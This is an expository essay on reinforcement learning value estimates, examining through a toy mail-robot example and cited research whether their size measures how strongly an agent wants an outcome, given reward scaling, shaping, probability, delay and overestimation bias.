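# Value estimates as measures of how much an AI agent wants an outcome

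## What value estimates are, and what it is to want something strongly

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Many such programs also learn to predict how much reward is still to come, and that prediction is called a value estimate. A chess program computes one for each position it evaluates, and a simulated robot's training code computes one for each posture. Researchers have started to look for something similar inside language models.

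A value estimate is the reward an agent is predicted to receive, in whatever units its training used, and mostly it doesn't match how much the agent wants an outcome. The two can look alike because the estimate rises when the agent is about to get what its training rewarded and falls when that becomes less likely, which is roughly how eagerness behaves in a person. If they really matched, anyone with access to an agent's internals could find out how badly it wants some outcome without waiting to see what it does. Only some comparisons between estimates bear on motivation, and identifying them requires a few definitions.

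### Return, value and advantage

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short handbook article by one of the field's founders, describes a loop. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action; one step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinking each reward once more for every extra step of delay:

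G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The reward can be any single number the designer chooses, such as 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty for failing, a penalty at each step for the energy used, or a weighted sum of these.

Each run of events has its own return, and a value is the average return over the runs that might follow. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps to its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy after that. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists advantage among the common measures of an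 action's influence on the outcome.

Suppose a mail robot stands at a junction, and γ is 0.9. If it turns right, it collects a letter on the next step for a reward of 4, and the episode ends. If it turns left, it goes down a corridor and collects a parcel on the third step for a reward of 10. Then:

- Q(junction, right) = 4
- Q(junction, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1

If the robot's current policy turns left 80% of the time, V(junction) is 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.28. The advantage of turning left is +0.82 and that of turning right is −3.28. V depends on the policy as well as on the rewards. A robot that turned left only half the time would have a V of 6.05 at the same junction, even though the rewards are the same.

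The agent has to learn these values from experience. The simplest method is to record the returns that actually follow each state and average them. When a neural network takes the place of a table, averaging becomes regression: training adjusts the network until its output for a state lies as close as possible to the returns that followed it. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the episode to end. After each step it compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum:

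V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the current estimate for the junction is 5, and the estimate for the first square of the corridor is already correct at 9. The robot turns left and receives no reward. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1, so with α at 0.1 the estimate for the junction rises to 5.31. The estimates converge on the true values over many repetitions, under conditions that Barto mentions.

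### Critics, value heads and probes

In an actor-critic agent, the actor holds the policy and chooses the actions, while the critic holds the value estimates. If an action leads to a state with a higher estimate than the last one, training makes that action more likely in future, and if the estimate drops, less likely. Barto, Sutton and Anderson used this design in 1983 to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Since the critic is there to train the actor, engineers can often leave it out of the finished agent. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor. It computes Q for every available action and takes the one with the largest value, apart from occasional random moves to explore.

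In deep reinforcement learning, both the policy and the value function are neural networks, and Pignatelli and colleagues note that the two often share some of their parameters. A shared network has one output for the policy and another, called the value head, for the value estimate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a value head, and so does its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero. Both programs still use the value estimate after training, because their search relies on it to compare lines of play.

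A language model usually comes with neither, so researchers fit a probe, a small and often linear model that they train to read some quantity from the larger network's internal activations. The quantity might be the chance of success, or something like valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Whoever builds the probe decides what to look for, so its output is less strictly defined than a critic's. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence for valence in language models, researchers who had found a "valence" component in a model's activations did not then systematically study how activation along it related to behaviour.

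### The marks of a strong want

To measure how much an agent wants an outcome, a value estimate would have to track the strength of the agent's desire for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that most accounts equate a desire's strength with its power over action, though some philosophers disagree. On these accounts, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on the first when all else is equal and the agent believes that it could satisfy either desire but not both.

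That only yields an ordering. To measure magnitudes, animal researchers make animals work for a resource. Asher et al. (2009) describe the premise that a highly motivated animal will work harder than a weakly motivated one, for example by pushing a heavier door or pressing a lever more times. Cooper and Mason discuss the reservation price, the most effort an individual will make for access; farmed mink worked harder for food and swimming water than for tunnels, toys or an empty compartment. Addiction researchers use a progressive-ratio test, in which each further dose requires exponentially more work than the last. An animal's break-point is the most responses it will make for one reward.

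All of these measures have flaws. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* warns that break-points are hard to compare between studies, even for the same reward, and can't be compared between different rewards. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* raises the question of whether any single number can quantify motivation, and considers the total work an animal will do as one candidate. But total work rises and then falls as each reward takes more work to earn, so the figure depends on how much work the experimenter requires per reward.

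The mail robot has a reservation price too. Suppose it always takes the action with the higher Q-value, and its estimates account for a toll at the entrance to the corridor. At a toll of 3, turning left is worth 5.1, and the robot turns left. At a toll of 5, turning left is worth 3.1, and the robot goes for the letter instead. The largest toll it will accept is 4.1, which is the difference between the two Q-values without a toll, not the size of either.

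What someone would give up for an outcome at a single moment doesn't show how long they will go on wanting it. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman gives the example of professional athletes, who keep wanting to compete through years of strict schedules, diets and pressure that might have worn the desire away. On this view, a strong desire tends to persist despite such difficulties. Burdman takes a pluralist position, on which a desire can be strong in its felt intensity, effect on learning, motivational force, persistence or frequency of recurrence, and no one of these is the real measure of strength.

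We define an artificial agent's strength of motivation by its behaviour, because we can't directly observe the intensity of any feelings it may have. Strength of motivation is how much the agent would give up, and how much difficulty it would bear, to bring about an outcome. We can judge it from what the agent chooses, what it would trade for the outcome, how long it persists and how hard it is to divert.

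Worth, optimism and commitment are easy to confuse with wanting something strongly. Worth is the weight an outcome carries for the agent if it happens. Burdman borrows the case of a mathematician who wants a proposition to be true but can do nothing to make it so. Optimism is a high estimate of one's chances. In an experiment Burdman cites, smokers reported stronger craving when they believed they could smoke soon, and he thinks the change reflects something other than a stronger desire. Commitment is the tendency to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles, temptations or new information. In another of Burdman's cases, a pregnant woman who has never much liked strawberries may one day crave them intensely, without any lasting disposition behind the craving.

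### Why anyone would look inside

Even if the strength of a want shows in behaviour, watching an agent in familiar situations reveals little about it. Suppose two robots are each trained with a reward of 4 for the letter, but one gets 10 for the parcel and the other gets 1,000. If they always take the action with the higher Q, both turn left at the junction, towards the parcel, every time, and we couldn't tell them apart even after a thousand trips. The difference shows only when somebody raises the toll or blocks the corridor, and it may be late to find out by then.

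Burdman points out that a person's desire can be strong and never lead to action, because a stronger desire keeps outweighing it or because something prevents the person from acting at all. Readiness to act is also a noisy measure of desire. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants a child to do well is readier to act on that desire when wide awake than when half asleep, though the child's welfare probably matters to them just as much when they are sleepy.

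Choices can reveal how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, if there are enough of them and they are of the right kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to recover degrees of preference from choices between gambles, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) builds on their axioms. One of these axioms is that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is an indifference point, a probability p at which a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. If C is getting nothing, and is worth zero, then B is worth p times as much as A. For example, a robot that cares about a letter 0.4 times as much as a parcel is indifferent between a sure letter and a 40% chance of a parcel, leaving delay aside.

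This works in theory, but it requires offering the agent many unusual gambles that it may never have met in training. A value estimate is appealing mainly because it is a number inside the network that is available in every state, before the agent chooses and without any gambles.

### The argument in four premises

Two theories give some reason to treat value estimates as measures of wanting. The first is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions on preferences would make it true. The second is Arpaly and Schroeder's philosophical theory that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, in the sense of letting it drive learning, and that the stronger the desire, the larger the reward.

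Both theories tie wanting to reward, though, and a value estimate is a forecast of reward. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by what they call direction of fit: a belief succeeds by matching the world, while the world satisfies a desire by coming to match it. When the mail robot's estimate disagrees with what happens, temporal-difference learning changes the estimate. On that test the estimate looks like a belief about future reward. Yet in a Q-learning agent the same number picks the action, which is the job people usually assign to desires. Getting from the forecast to the strength of a want therefore needs some further claims:

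1. The size of the estimate means the same thing in different agents.
2. A high estimate reflects the outcome's worth, not the agent's chances of getting it.
3. The estimate governs what the agent does.
4. What governs choice also measures commitment.

If all four hold, then the agent with the higher estimate wants its outcome more, and will hold on to it more firmly.

That sizes carry over from one agent to another seems natural because the definition does. Every critic estimates expected return, often with the same few lines of code, and two agents trained on one task with one reward function do produce numbers that an engineer can sensibly compare. (What becomes of the comparison when designers choose different reward scales is another matter.)

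The value estimates at the junction seem to track worth just as well. Success there is certain, so the estimates differ only through reward and delay, and doubling the reward for the parcel doubles the Q-value of turning left. Designers can also make value estimates depend explicitly on what the agent wants. In *Neural networks with motivation* (2019), the Q-function takes the agent's motivation as an input separate from its state, so the same action in the same place can have a different value when the motivation changes.

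If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q, its value estimates determine its behaviour by construction. In an actor-critic agent, the influence is less direct. Training adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to its estimated advantage, so the critic's estimates have influenced everything the actor has learned to do.

As for commitment, anyone who thinks that a desire's strength is simply its power over action will expect stronger desires to be more persistent. The toll example seems to support this, since the wider the gap between the two Q-values, the bigger the obstacle needed to turn the robot away from the parcel. Similarly, *Do bots feel bad?* describes the motivational force of pleasure and displeasure as growing with their intensity.

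Some uses of the argument don't need all four premises. Comparing one robot's value estimates for the parcel and the letter doesn't require the premise that sizes can be compared between agents, and predicting only the next turn doesn't require the premise about commitment. But concluding that one system would be harder to stop than another because its value estimate is higher requires all four.

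## Why the size of a value estimate depends on the reward scale

The mail robot gets 4 for a letter and 10 for a parcel because its designer chose those numbers. If the designer had chosen 400 and 1,000 instead, the robot would have learned to make the same turns, but its value estimates would have been a hundred times larger. This counts against the premise that the size of an estimate means the same thing in different agents. So does the fact that a designer can add to the rewards in ways that raise or lower the estimates by almost any amount without changing the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return from every state.

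### Multiplying the rewards, or adding a constant

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number k. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it grows by the same factor:

kr₁ + γkr₂ + γ²kr₃ + … = kG

Multiplying every reward by k therefore multiplies V, Q and the advantages by k. With k at 100, the Q-values at the junction are 810 for turning left and 400 for turning right, so turning left still has the higher value. The robot's reservation price for the corridor rises from 4.1 to 410. This increase doesn't indicate stronger motivation, because the toll is a negative reward and is also multiplied by 100, so the robot pays and refuses the same tolls as before.

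Raising only the parcel's reward is a different matter, since the robot will then accept larger tolls.

Adding a constant also moves the estimates. Suppose the robot patrols the building for ever, and its designer adds c to the reward at every step. Every return then gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every V and every Q by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. At γ = 0.99, one extra point per step adds 100 to every estimate.

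In a task that never ends, such an offset can make up most of the estimate. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two steps. State A has a value of 6.15 when the discount factor γ is 0.8 and 101.01 when γ is 0.99. Every state's value includes the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting this shared part leaves A with values of 1.15 and 1.01. The paper treats the discount factor as a setting of the learning algorithm, not as part of the problem. An engineer who raises it from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore makes the estimate for A about sixteen times larger, although the events in the loop stay the same.

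In tasks that can end, adding a constant does change behaviour, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. The mail robot's episode lasts one step if it fetches the letter and three if it fetches the parcel. With c added at every step:

- Q(junction, right) = 4 + c
- Q(junction, left) = 8.1 + c + 0.9c + 0.81c = 8.1 + 2.71c

At c = −3, turning right is worth 1 and turning left is worth −0.03, so the robot goes for the letter. A positive constant can distort the robot's behavior more. If the robot can also stand still at the junction, and every step gives an extra reward of 2, standing still forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 while fetching the parcel is worth only 13.52, so the robot never picks anything up.

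### Shaping the rewards

Engineers often add small bonuses for progress to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. Careless bonuses can cause the same problem as the constant. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If it also gets 3 points for every step in the right direction, and no penalty for going back, it earns more by circling than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

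Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses of the wrong form and gave a form that is safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step back now costs the bicycle whatever the step forward earned it. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

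[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Any state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero, or the last term would not vanish. The total is the same whatever the agent does after s₀, so it can't affect which action is best there. V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s), while the advantage doesn't change. Klassen notes that these identities hold for every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

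The constant bonus is a special case, because F equals c when Φ(s) is −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But where an episode can end, the final state needs a potential of zero, so the potential can't be the same everywhere. This is why the constant did harm at the junction but not on patrol.

### A robot whose value estimates are all zero

The designer may choose any potential, including the optimal value function itself, which researchers write as V*. For the mail robot, V* is 8.1 at the junction, 9 on the first square of the corridor, 10 on the second, and 0 once the episode is over. With Φ = V*, the rewards become:

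- junction to first square: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0
- first square to second square: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- collecting the parcel: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0
- collecting the letter: 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 8.1 = −4.1

The parcel now brings no reward, and the letter brings a negative one. The optimal value is zero in every state, so the critic's estimates would show no sign of eagerness, even one step away from the parcel. Yet the Q-values at the junction are 0 for left and −4.1 for right, so the robot still turns left and will accept a penalty of up to 4.1 to do so.

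Klassen points out that setting Φ to V* would make learning easy, so a good way for engineers to design a potential is to approximate V*. In one experiment he describes, an agent crossing a grid receives a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough approximation of V*. A critic trained with a potential closer to V* will give estimates closer to zero.

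Two learners can behave identically throughout training but have different Q-values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but has the potential function Φ built into its initial Q-values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Their Q-values in each state s differ by Φ(s) throughout.

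*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different quantities reveal about the reward function behind them. A Q-function determines the reward function almost completely, since two reward functions with the same Q-function can differ only in how they spread an action's average reward over the states it might lead to. An optimal policy reveals far less. In a task without an end, we can assign an arbitrary number Ψ(s) to every state and always find rewards that make Ψ the optimal value function without changing the optimal policy. The rewards only have to make the expected reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equal to Ψ(s) for an optimal action and less than Ψ(s) for any other action.

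So the size of a value estimate carries information, but much of it is about choices by the designer that do not affect how an optimal agent behaves. The next table shows how each change affects several quantities.

| Quantity | Multiply rewards by k | Add c per step (task without end) | Shape with potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) and Q(s,a) | grow by k | rise by c/(1 − γ) | fall by Φ(s) |
| Difference in V between two states | grows by k | same | changes unless Φ is equal in both |
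| Advantage | grows by k | same | same |
| Ratio of two advantages | same | same | same |
| Optimal policy | same | same | same |

The second row matters because a rise in value as the agent approaches something looks like excitement, yet the rise disappears in the shaped robot. Advantages are a better measure because only multiplication affects them, and dividing one advantage by another removes that effect. A measure of motivation must use such ratios if it is to stay the same under all three changes.

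### What common algorithms do with scale

Designers of learning algorithms mostly treat the reward scale as a nuisance, because they want the same settings to work on tasks with very different scores. Many algorithms therefore remove some or all of the scale before it can affect the actor or the choice of action.

DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping changes the relative sizes of rewards, which multiplying them by a constant would not. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can change what an agent pursues. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost is worth between 100 and 1,600, but after clipping each counts as 1. The agent trained on clipped rewards showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets, while an agent trained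 on the full rewards learned to hunt the ghosts.

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called PopArt to train that second agent. The network produces a normalised output n, and the program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns. The value estimate is σn + μ. If μ is 500, σ is 200 and n is 1.5, the estimate is 800. If all rewards had been 100 times larger, the estimate would be 80,000, but n would still be 1.5.

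*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to actor-critic agents, where the actor learns only from the normalised values. Either the normalised output n or the unnormalised value σn + μ could be called such an agent's value estimate. Neither is much good for comparing agents, because σn + μ depends on the reward scale and n depends on the returns the agent usually gets. As an agent improves at a game, μ rises, and the same expected return produces a lower n. Hessel and colleagues also kept a separate μ and σ for each of 57 Atari games, so a normalised output of 1.5 may represent different numbers of points in different games.

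DreamerV3, a more recent program also from DeepMind researchers, handles reward scale differently. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) wanted the amount of exploration not to depend on arbitrary scaling of the rewards. When they update the actor, they divide the returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that range is greater than 1. This removes the scale of large rewards but leaves very small ones unchanged, because dividing small returns by a tiny range would magnify the noise in the critic's estimates. They contrast this with the more usual practice of normalising advantages, citing the widely used algorithm PPO.

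Soft actor-critic, an algorithm popular in robotics, rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A temperature sets how much entropy counts relative to return. In the original version, the reward scale controlled the temperature indirectly, as *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) explains. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaced this with automatic tuning, which raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below a chosen level and lowers it when the entropy is above that level. This is now the usual practice, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

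| Method | What it does with scale | Effect of multiplying all rewards by 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping (DQN) | cuts each reward to between −1 and 1 | none if every non-zero reward already had a size of 1 or more | van Hasselt and colleagues |
| PopArt in an actor-critic agent | normalises returns by a running mean and standard deviation | the estimate grows a hundredfold and the actor's updates stay the same | Hessel and colleagues |
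| Advantage normalisation (PPO) | brings advantages to a standard size | the actor's updates stay the same | Hafner and colleagues |
| Return normalisation (DreamerV3) | divides by the range of returns if it exceeds 1 | none on the actor if the range was already above 1 | Hafner and colleagues |
| Tuned temperature (soft actor-critic) | adjusts the temperature to reach a target entropy | the temperature rises about a hundredfold and the policy stays equally random | *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* |

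Someone comparing two agents' critics would need to know which of these methods each one used, and whether the value estimates were taken before or after normalisation.

### When the scale shows in behaviour

Scale has a much better claim to matter in agents that choose partly at random. A common rule makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. With two actions available, the better one has probability

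1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ))

where the gap is the difference between their Q-values. At τ = 1, a gap of 1 gives the better action a probability of about 73%, and a gap of 10 gives it about 99.995%. If τ stays fixed, multiplying all the rewards by 10 turns an agent that wavers into one that almost never takes the worse option.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses actions by a softmax over their optimal values, its action probabilities and temperature together determine its reward function, apart from shaping and the spreading of reward over next states. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore infer the reward scale from the agent's behaviour. This is possible because the agent errs less often when the best action is better by a wide margin. If it always took the best action, its behaviour would show only which action is best.

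Here, then, is a link between the size of value estimates and action, and anyone who thinks a desire's strength is its power over action might want to call it strength of desire. I think it is closer to decisiveness, and the tolls show why. Take the mail robot at τ = 1, and a second robot with the same temperature for which the designer has multiplied all rewards and tolls by 10:

| Toll (first robot / second robot) | First robot turns left | Second robot turns left |
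|---|---|---|
| 3 / 30 | 75% | 99.998% |
| 4.1 / 41 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.2 / 42 | 48% | 27% |

Both robots have the same indifference point. The second applies the same trade-off more consistently, but it isn't willing to give up more for the parcel. Slightly above the indifference point, it is more easily deterred from pursuing the parcel than the first robot is, which would be very odd if a larger scale meant a stronger desire for the parcel.

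The second robot may care more about the parcel, the letter and the tolls, since an apathetic person may waver over every choice. Or it may care no more than the first robot and make fewer mistakes. Its choices would look the same either way. They also depend only on Q divided by τ, so a gap of 10 at a temperature of 10 brings the probability back to 73%. The temperature works rather like the drowsiness of the half-asleep parent in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example. Decisiveness still helps predict what an agent will do next. Working it out from a critic requires the gap and the temperature but not the height of the estimate, because Q-values of 1,000 and 1,001 produce the same behaviour as 0 and 1 at the same temperature.

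### How scale changes the course of training

The results about optimal policies assume that the agent finds one. Real training stops after a finite time, and the reward scale can affect which policy the agent has learned by then.

Part of the reason is that plain gradient descent changes a network's weights by an amount that depends on the size of the error. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling the size of the targets doubles the changes to the last layer and quadruples the changes to the layers below it. Without clipping, the typical size of these changes varied by a factor of more than a million across Atari games, and they concluded that no single learning rate could suit all of them. PopArt reduced the variation to a factor of less than a hundred for 95% of the games. However, *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's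 changes, seemed to neutralise many of the scale differences in agents with a single value head.

The effect is largest when one network learns many tasks, because tasks with bigger returns cause larger updates to the shared weights. Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, its median score was 0.3% without PopArt and 107.0% with it.

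This is the most substantial effect of scale, since it changes what the agent can do after training. Even so, I hesitate to say that the agent trained without PopArt wanted to win the high-scoring games more. It never had to choose between games, and learning some at the expense of others is a difference in skill. When an agent pursues several goals in one environment, though, skill and desire might be difficult to tell apart from outside, because an agent that is good at achieving only one of its goals will probably spend most of its time on that one.

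An agent with higher value estimates may also pursue its rewards less effectively than an agent with lower estimates trained for the same length of time. When Naik and colleagues shifted all the rewards in a problem by a constant, standard methods learned much less well, although the optimal policy was the same. Their explanation is that the agent has to learn the same large offset separately for each action, and small errors in the offset can hide the differences between actions. Subtracting the average reward solves this, and *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that, on average, doing so improved the performance of deep networks on simulated robots and Atari games.

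### The same difficulty with people

The same problem arises in utility theory. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, a person's choices between gambles don't determine a unique set of utilities for the outcomes. If u describes the person's preferences, so does any positive affine transformation of it, au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Skalse and colleagues apply this to agents by treating the return as a utility. Leaving aside events that can never happen, the only changes to the rewards that then preserve preferences between gambles are multiplication by a positive number and shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states.

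Suppose Ann's utilities are 10 for a concert, 4 for a film and 0 for an evening at home, and Ben's are 100, 90 and 0. Multiplying Ann's numbers by 50 gives 500, 200 and 0, which describe her choices just as well, so Ben's higher number for the concert doesn't show that he wants to go more than she does. With either set of numbers, Ann is indifferent between a sure film and a 40% chance of the concert, with an evening at home otherwise. For Ben, the chance would have to be 90%. Rescaling doesn't change these percentages, and they show that, relative to an evening at home, the film comes closer to the concert for Ben than for Ann. But their choices between gambles don't show how large one of Ann's units is in Ben's, which is why strengths of preference are so hard to compare between people.

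The designer of an artificial agent can look up its reward unit in the code. If one robot's rewards are 100 times another's, dividing its estimates by 100 puts both in the same units, so they can be compared as forecasts. To compare them as desires, however, we'd have to assume that a parcel matters equally to both robots, which is what the comparison was supposed to find out. Parcels play no part in a chess program's rewards, so to compare it with a mail robot, someone would have to find an outcome that both would give something up for, and then decide to count it as equally important to each.

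## How a value estimate mixes an outcome's worth with the chance of getting it

Suppose two mail robots each get a reward of 4 for a letter, and we decide to count a letter as equally important to both, so that their value estimates are in the same units. One robot's estimate could still be higher because that robot is more likely to get the outcome it wants, or will get it sooner. The estimate reflects the outcome's worth only if we can separate out the effects of probability and timing.

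### Chance, delay and worth

In the simplest case, there is a single outcome that the agent may or may not get, and no other reward. Call the outcome's worth w, the probability that the agent gets it p, and the number of steps of discounting t. Then:

V = p · γᵗ · w

For the parcel at the end of the corridor, p is 1, t is 2 and w is 10, which gives 8.1 as before. If the delay is uncertain, we replace γᵗ with its average over the possible delays.

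If we ignore delay, the first robot has a 90% chance of a parcel worth 10, so its estimate is 9. The second has a 20% chance of a crate worth 30, so its estimate is 6. The second robot has the lower estimate but values its outcome more, since a crate is worth 7.5 letters to the second robot and a parcel is worth 2.5 letters to the first.

The most that each robot will pay depends on when it has to pay. Suppose that its only alternative is to get nothing:

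| | First robot (parcel) | Second robot (crate) |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 10 | 30 |
| Chance | 90% | 20% |
| Value estimate | 9 | 6 |
| Highest toll it will pay in advance | 9 | 6 |
| Highest toll it will pay only on success | 10 | 30 |

The estimate predicts how large a toll the robot will accept in advance, and people also put less effort into a long shot. But that toll can change while the crate's worth to the robot stays the same. Suppose an engineer repairs a lift on the way to the crate, raising the second robot's chance to 90%. The robot will now accept a toll of up to 27 in advance, although the crate was worth 30 all along. Anyone who took the earlier 6 as the strength of its desire will have badly underestimated it.

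Delay has a similar effect. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a certain prize of 10 has a value of about 1 when it is 22 steps of discounting away. With γ at 0.99, the value is about 8. Whether this difference reflects how much the agent wants the prize depends on what the discount factor is for. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt interprets it as either a property of the problem that makes early rewards count for more, or a device that keeps values finite in tasks without an end. Impatience might be part of the agent's desire under the first interpretation, but hardly under the second. Risk can also look like impatience, because a 1% chance at every step that the episode ends before the prize arrives lowers the estimate exactly as much as reducing γ from 1 to 0.99.

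### How the estimate moves while the worth stays put

A return counts only future rewards, so the estimate falls once the agent has received its reward. The mail robot's estimate is 10 just before it collects the parcel and 0 afterwards. That zero means only that the episode holds no more reward, whereas people who win a medal they have wanted for years usually still value it. When the robot is at the junction the next morning, its estimate is 8.1 again.

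The estimate also depends on the agent's skill, because V is defined for a particular policy. A robot that loses its way in the corridor half the time has a Q-value of 4.05 for turning left. With practice this rises to 8.1, although the rewards have not changed. The same dependence matters when engineers train an agent to imitate an expert. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the imitator only approximates the expert's policy, so the expert's returns may be the wrong targets for the imitator's critic. The remedy is to run the imitator and train the critic on the imitator's returns. In games where only the result counts, the worth of winning is fixed, so a program's value estimate is close to a probability of winning.

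The estimate also depends on what the critic can observe. Suppose the robot never loses its way, but someone locks the corridor on half of all days and the critic has no information about the lock. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) shows that a critic trained by squared error is trained toward the average over whatever it cannot observe. For turning left, that average is again 4.05, although the correct value is 8.1 on days when the corridor is open and 0 on days when it is locked.

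Most agents can get more than one outcome, and then the estimate is a sum:

V = p₁γᵗ¹w₁ + p₂γᵗ²w₂ + …

An estimate of 6 could come from a certain reward of 6, a 20% chance of 30, or a certain 10 with a 40% risk of losing 10. Taking away the crate would reduce one of these estimates to zero and leave the others unchanged, but no one could tell from the number 6 which agent is which. Someone would need to measure an outcome's chance and delay separately to work out its worth.

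### When the estimate is wrong

All of these estimates were correct forecasts. Neural networks make errors, and in Q-learning the errors tend to go upwards.

The reason is that Q-learning updates an estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and it takes the best action to be the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates will be too high by chance and others too low, and the maximum favours those that are too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this bias for n equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by

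ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions and errors of up to 1 in either direction, the bias is about 0.67, even though each estimate taken alone is right on average. Discounting shrinks it slightly before it enters the update, but the next update builds on the inflated value. In one of their set-ups, a simulated robot could earn at most 1 by reaching its goal, and the learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more.

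Thrun and Schwartz expected less upward bias in games than in navigation, because a player often has only a few good moves while a robot can take many similarly good routes. One estimate may therefore be higher than another only because the agent has more equally good options.

In Van Hasselt's roulette example, an agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or leave the table for a reward of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates with one common learning-rate schedule, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. An agent that chose the action with the highest estimated value would never have left the table, and would have looked like a keen gambler even though its rewards gave it no reason to gamble.

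The error changed the agent's choices there because it raised the estimates for the bets but not the estimate for leaving. *ADDQ* (2025) points out that overestimation changes an agent's choices only when it differs between the options. If the estimate for leaving had been too high by the same amount, the agent would have left, as it should, and the error would have misled only someone reading its estimates.

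Van Hasselt's solution, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates trained on different experience. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so if the first set overestimates an action by chance, that error doesn't enter the value. The method can underestimate values instead. Double DQN applies part of this idea to deep networks, using an older copy of the network as the second set.

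Overestimation is still common. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, compared predictions with the returns agents then achieved and found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their own method, which explicitly trains two Q-functions, reduced the error in 42 games but didn't remove it. When they put the two functions in separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the agents played somewhat worse than with shared layers. So a critic can become more accurate without the agent getting better at its task.

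TD3 is an actor-critic method for continuous actions that takes the lower of two value estimates. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) says that it can underestimate values, but *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the methods that still overestimate them.

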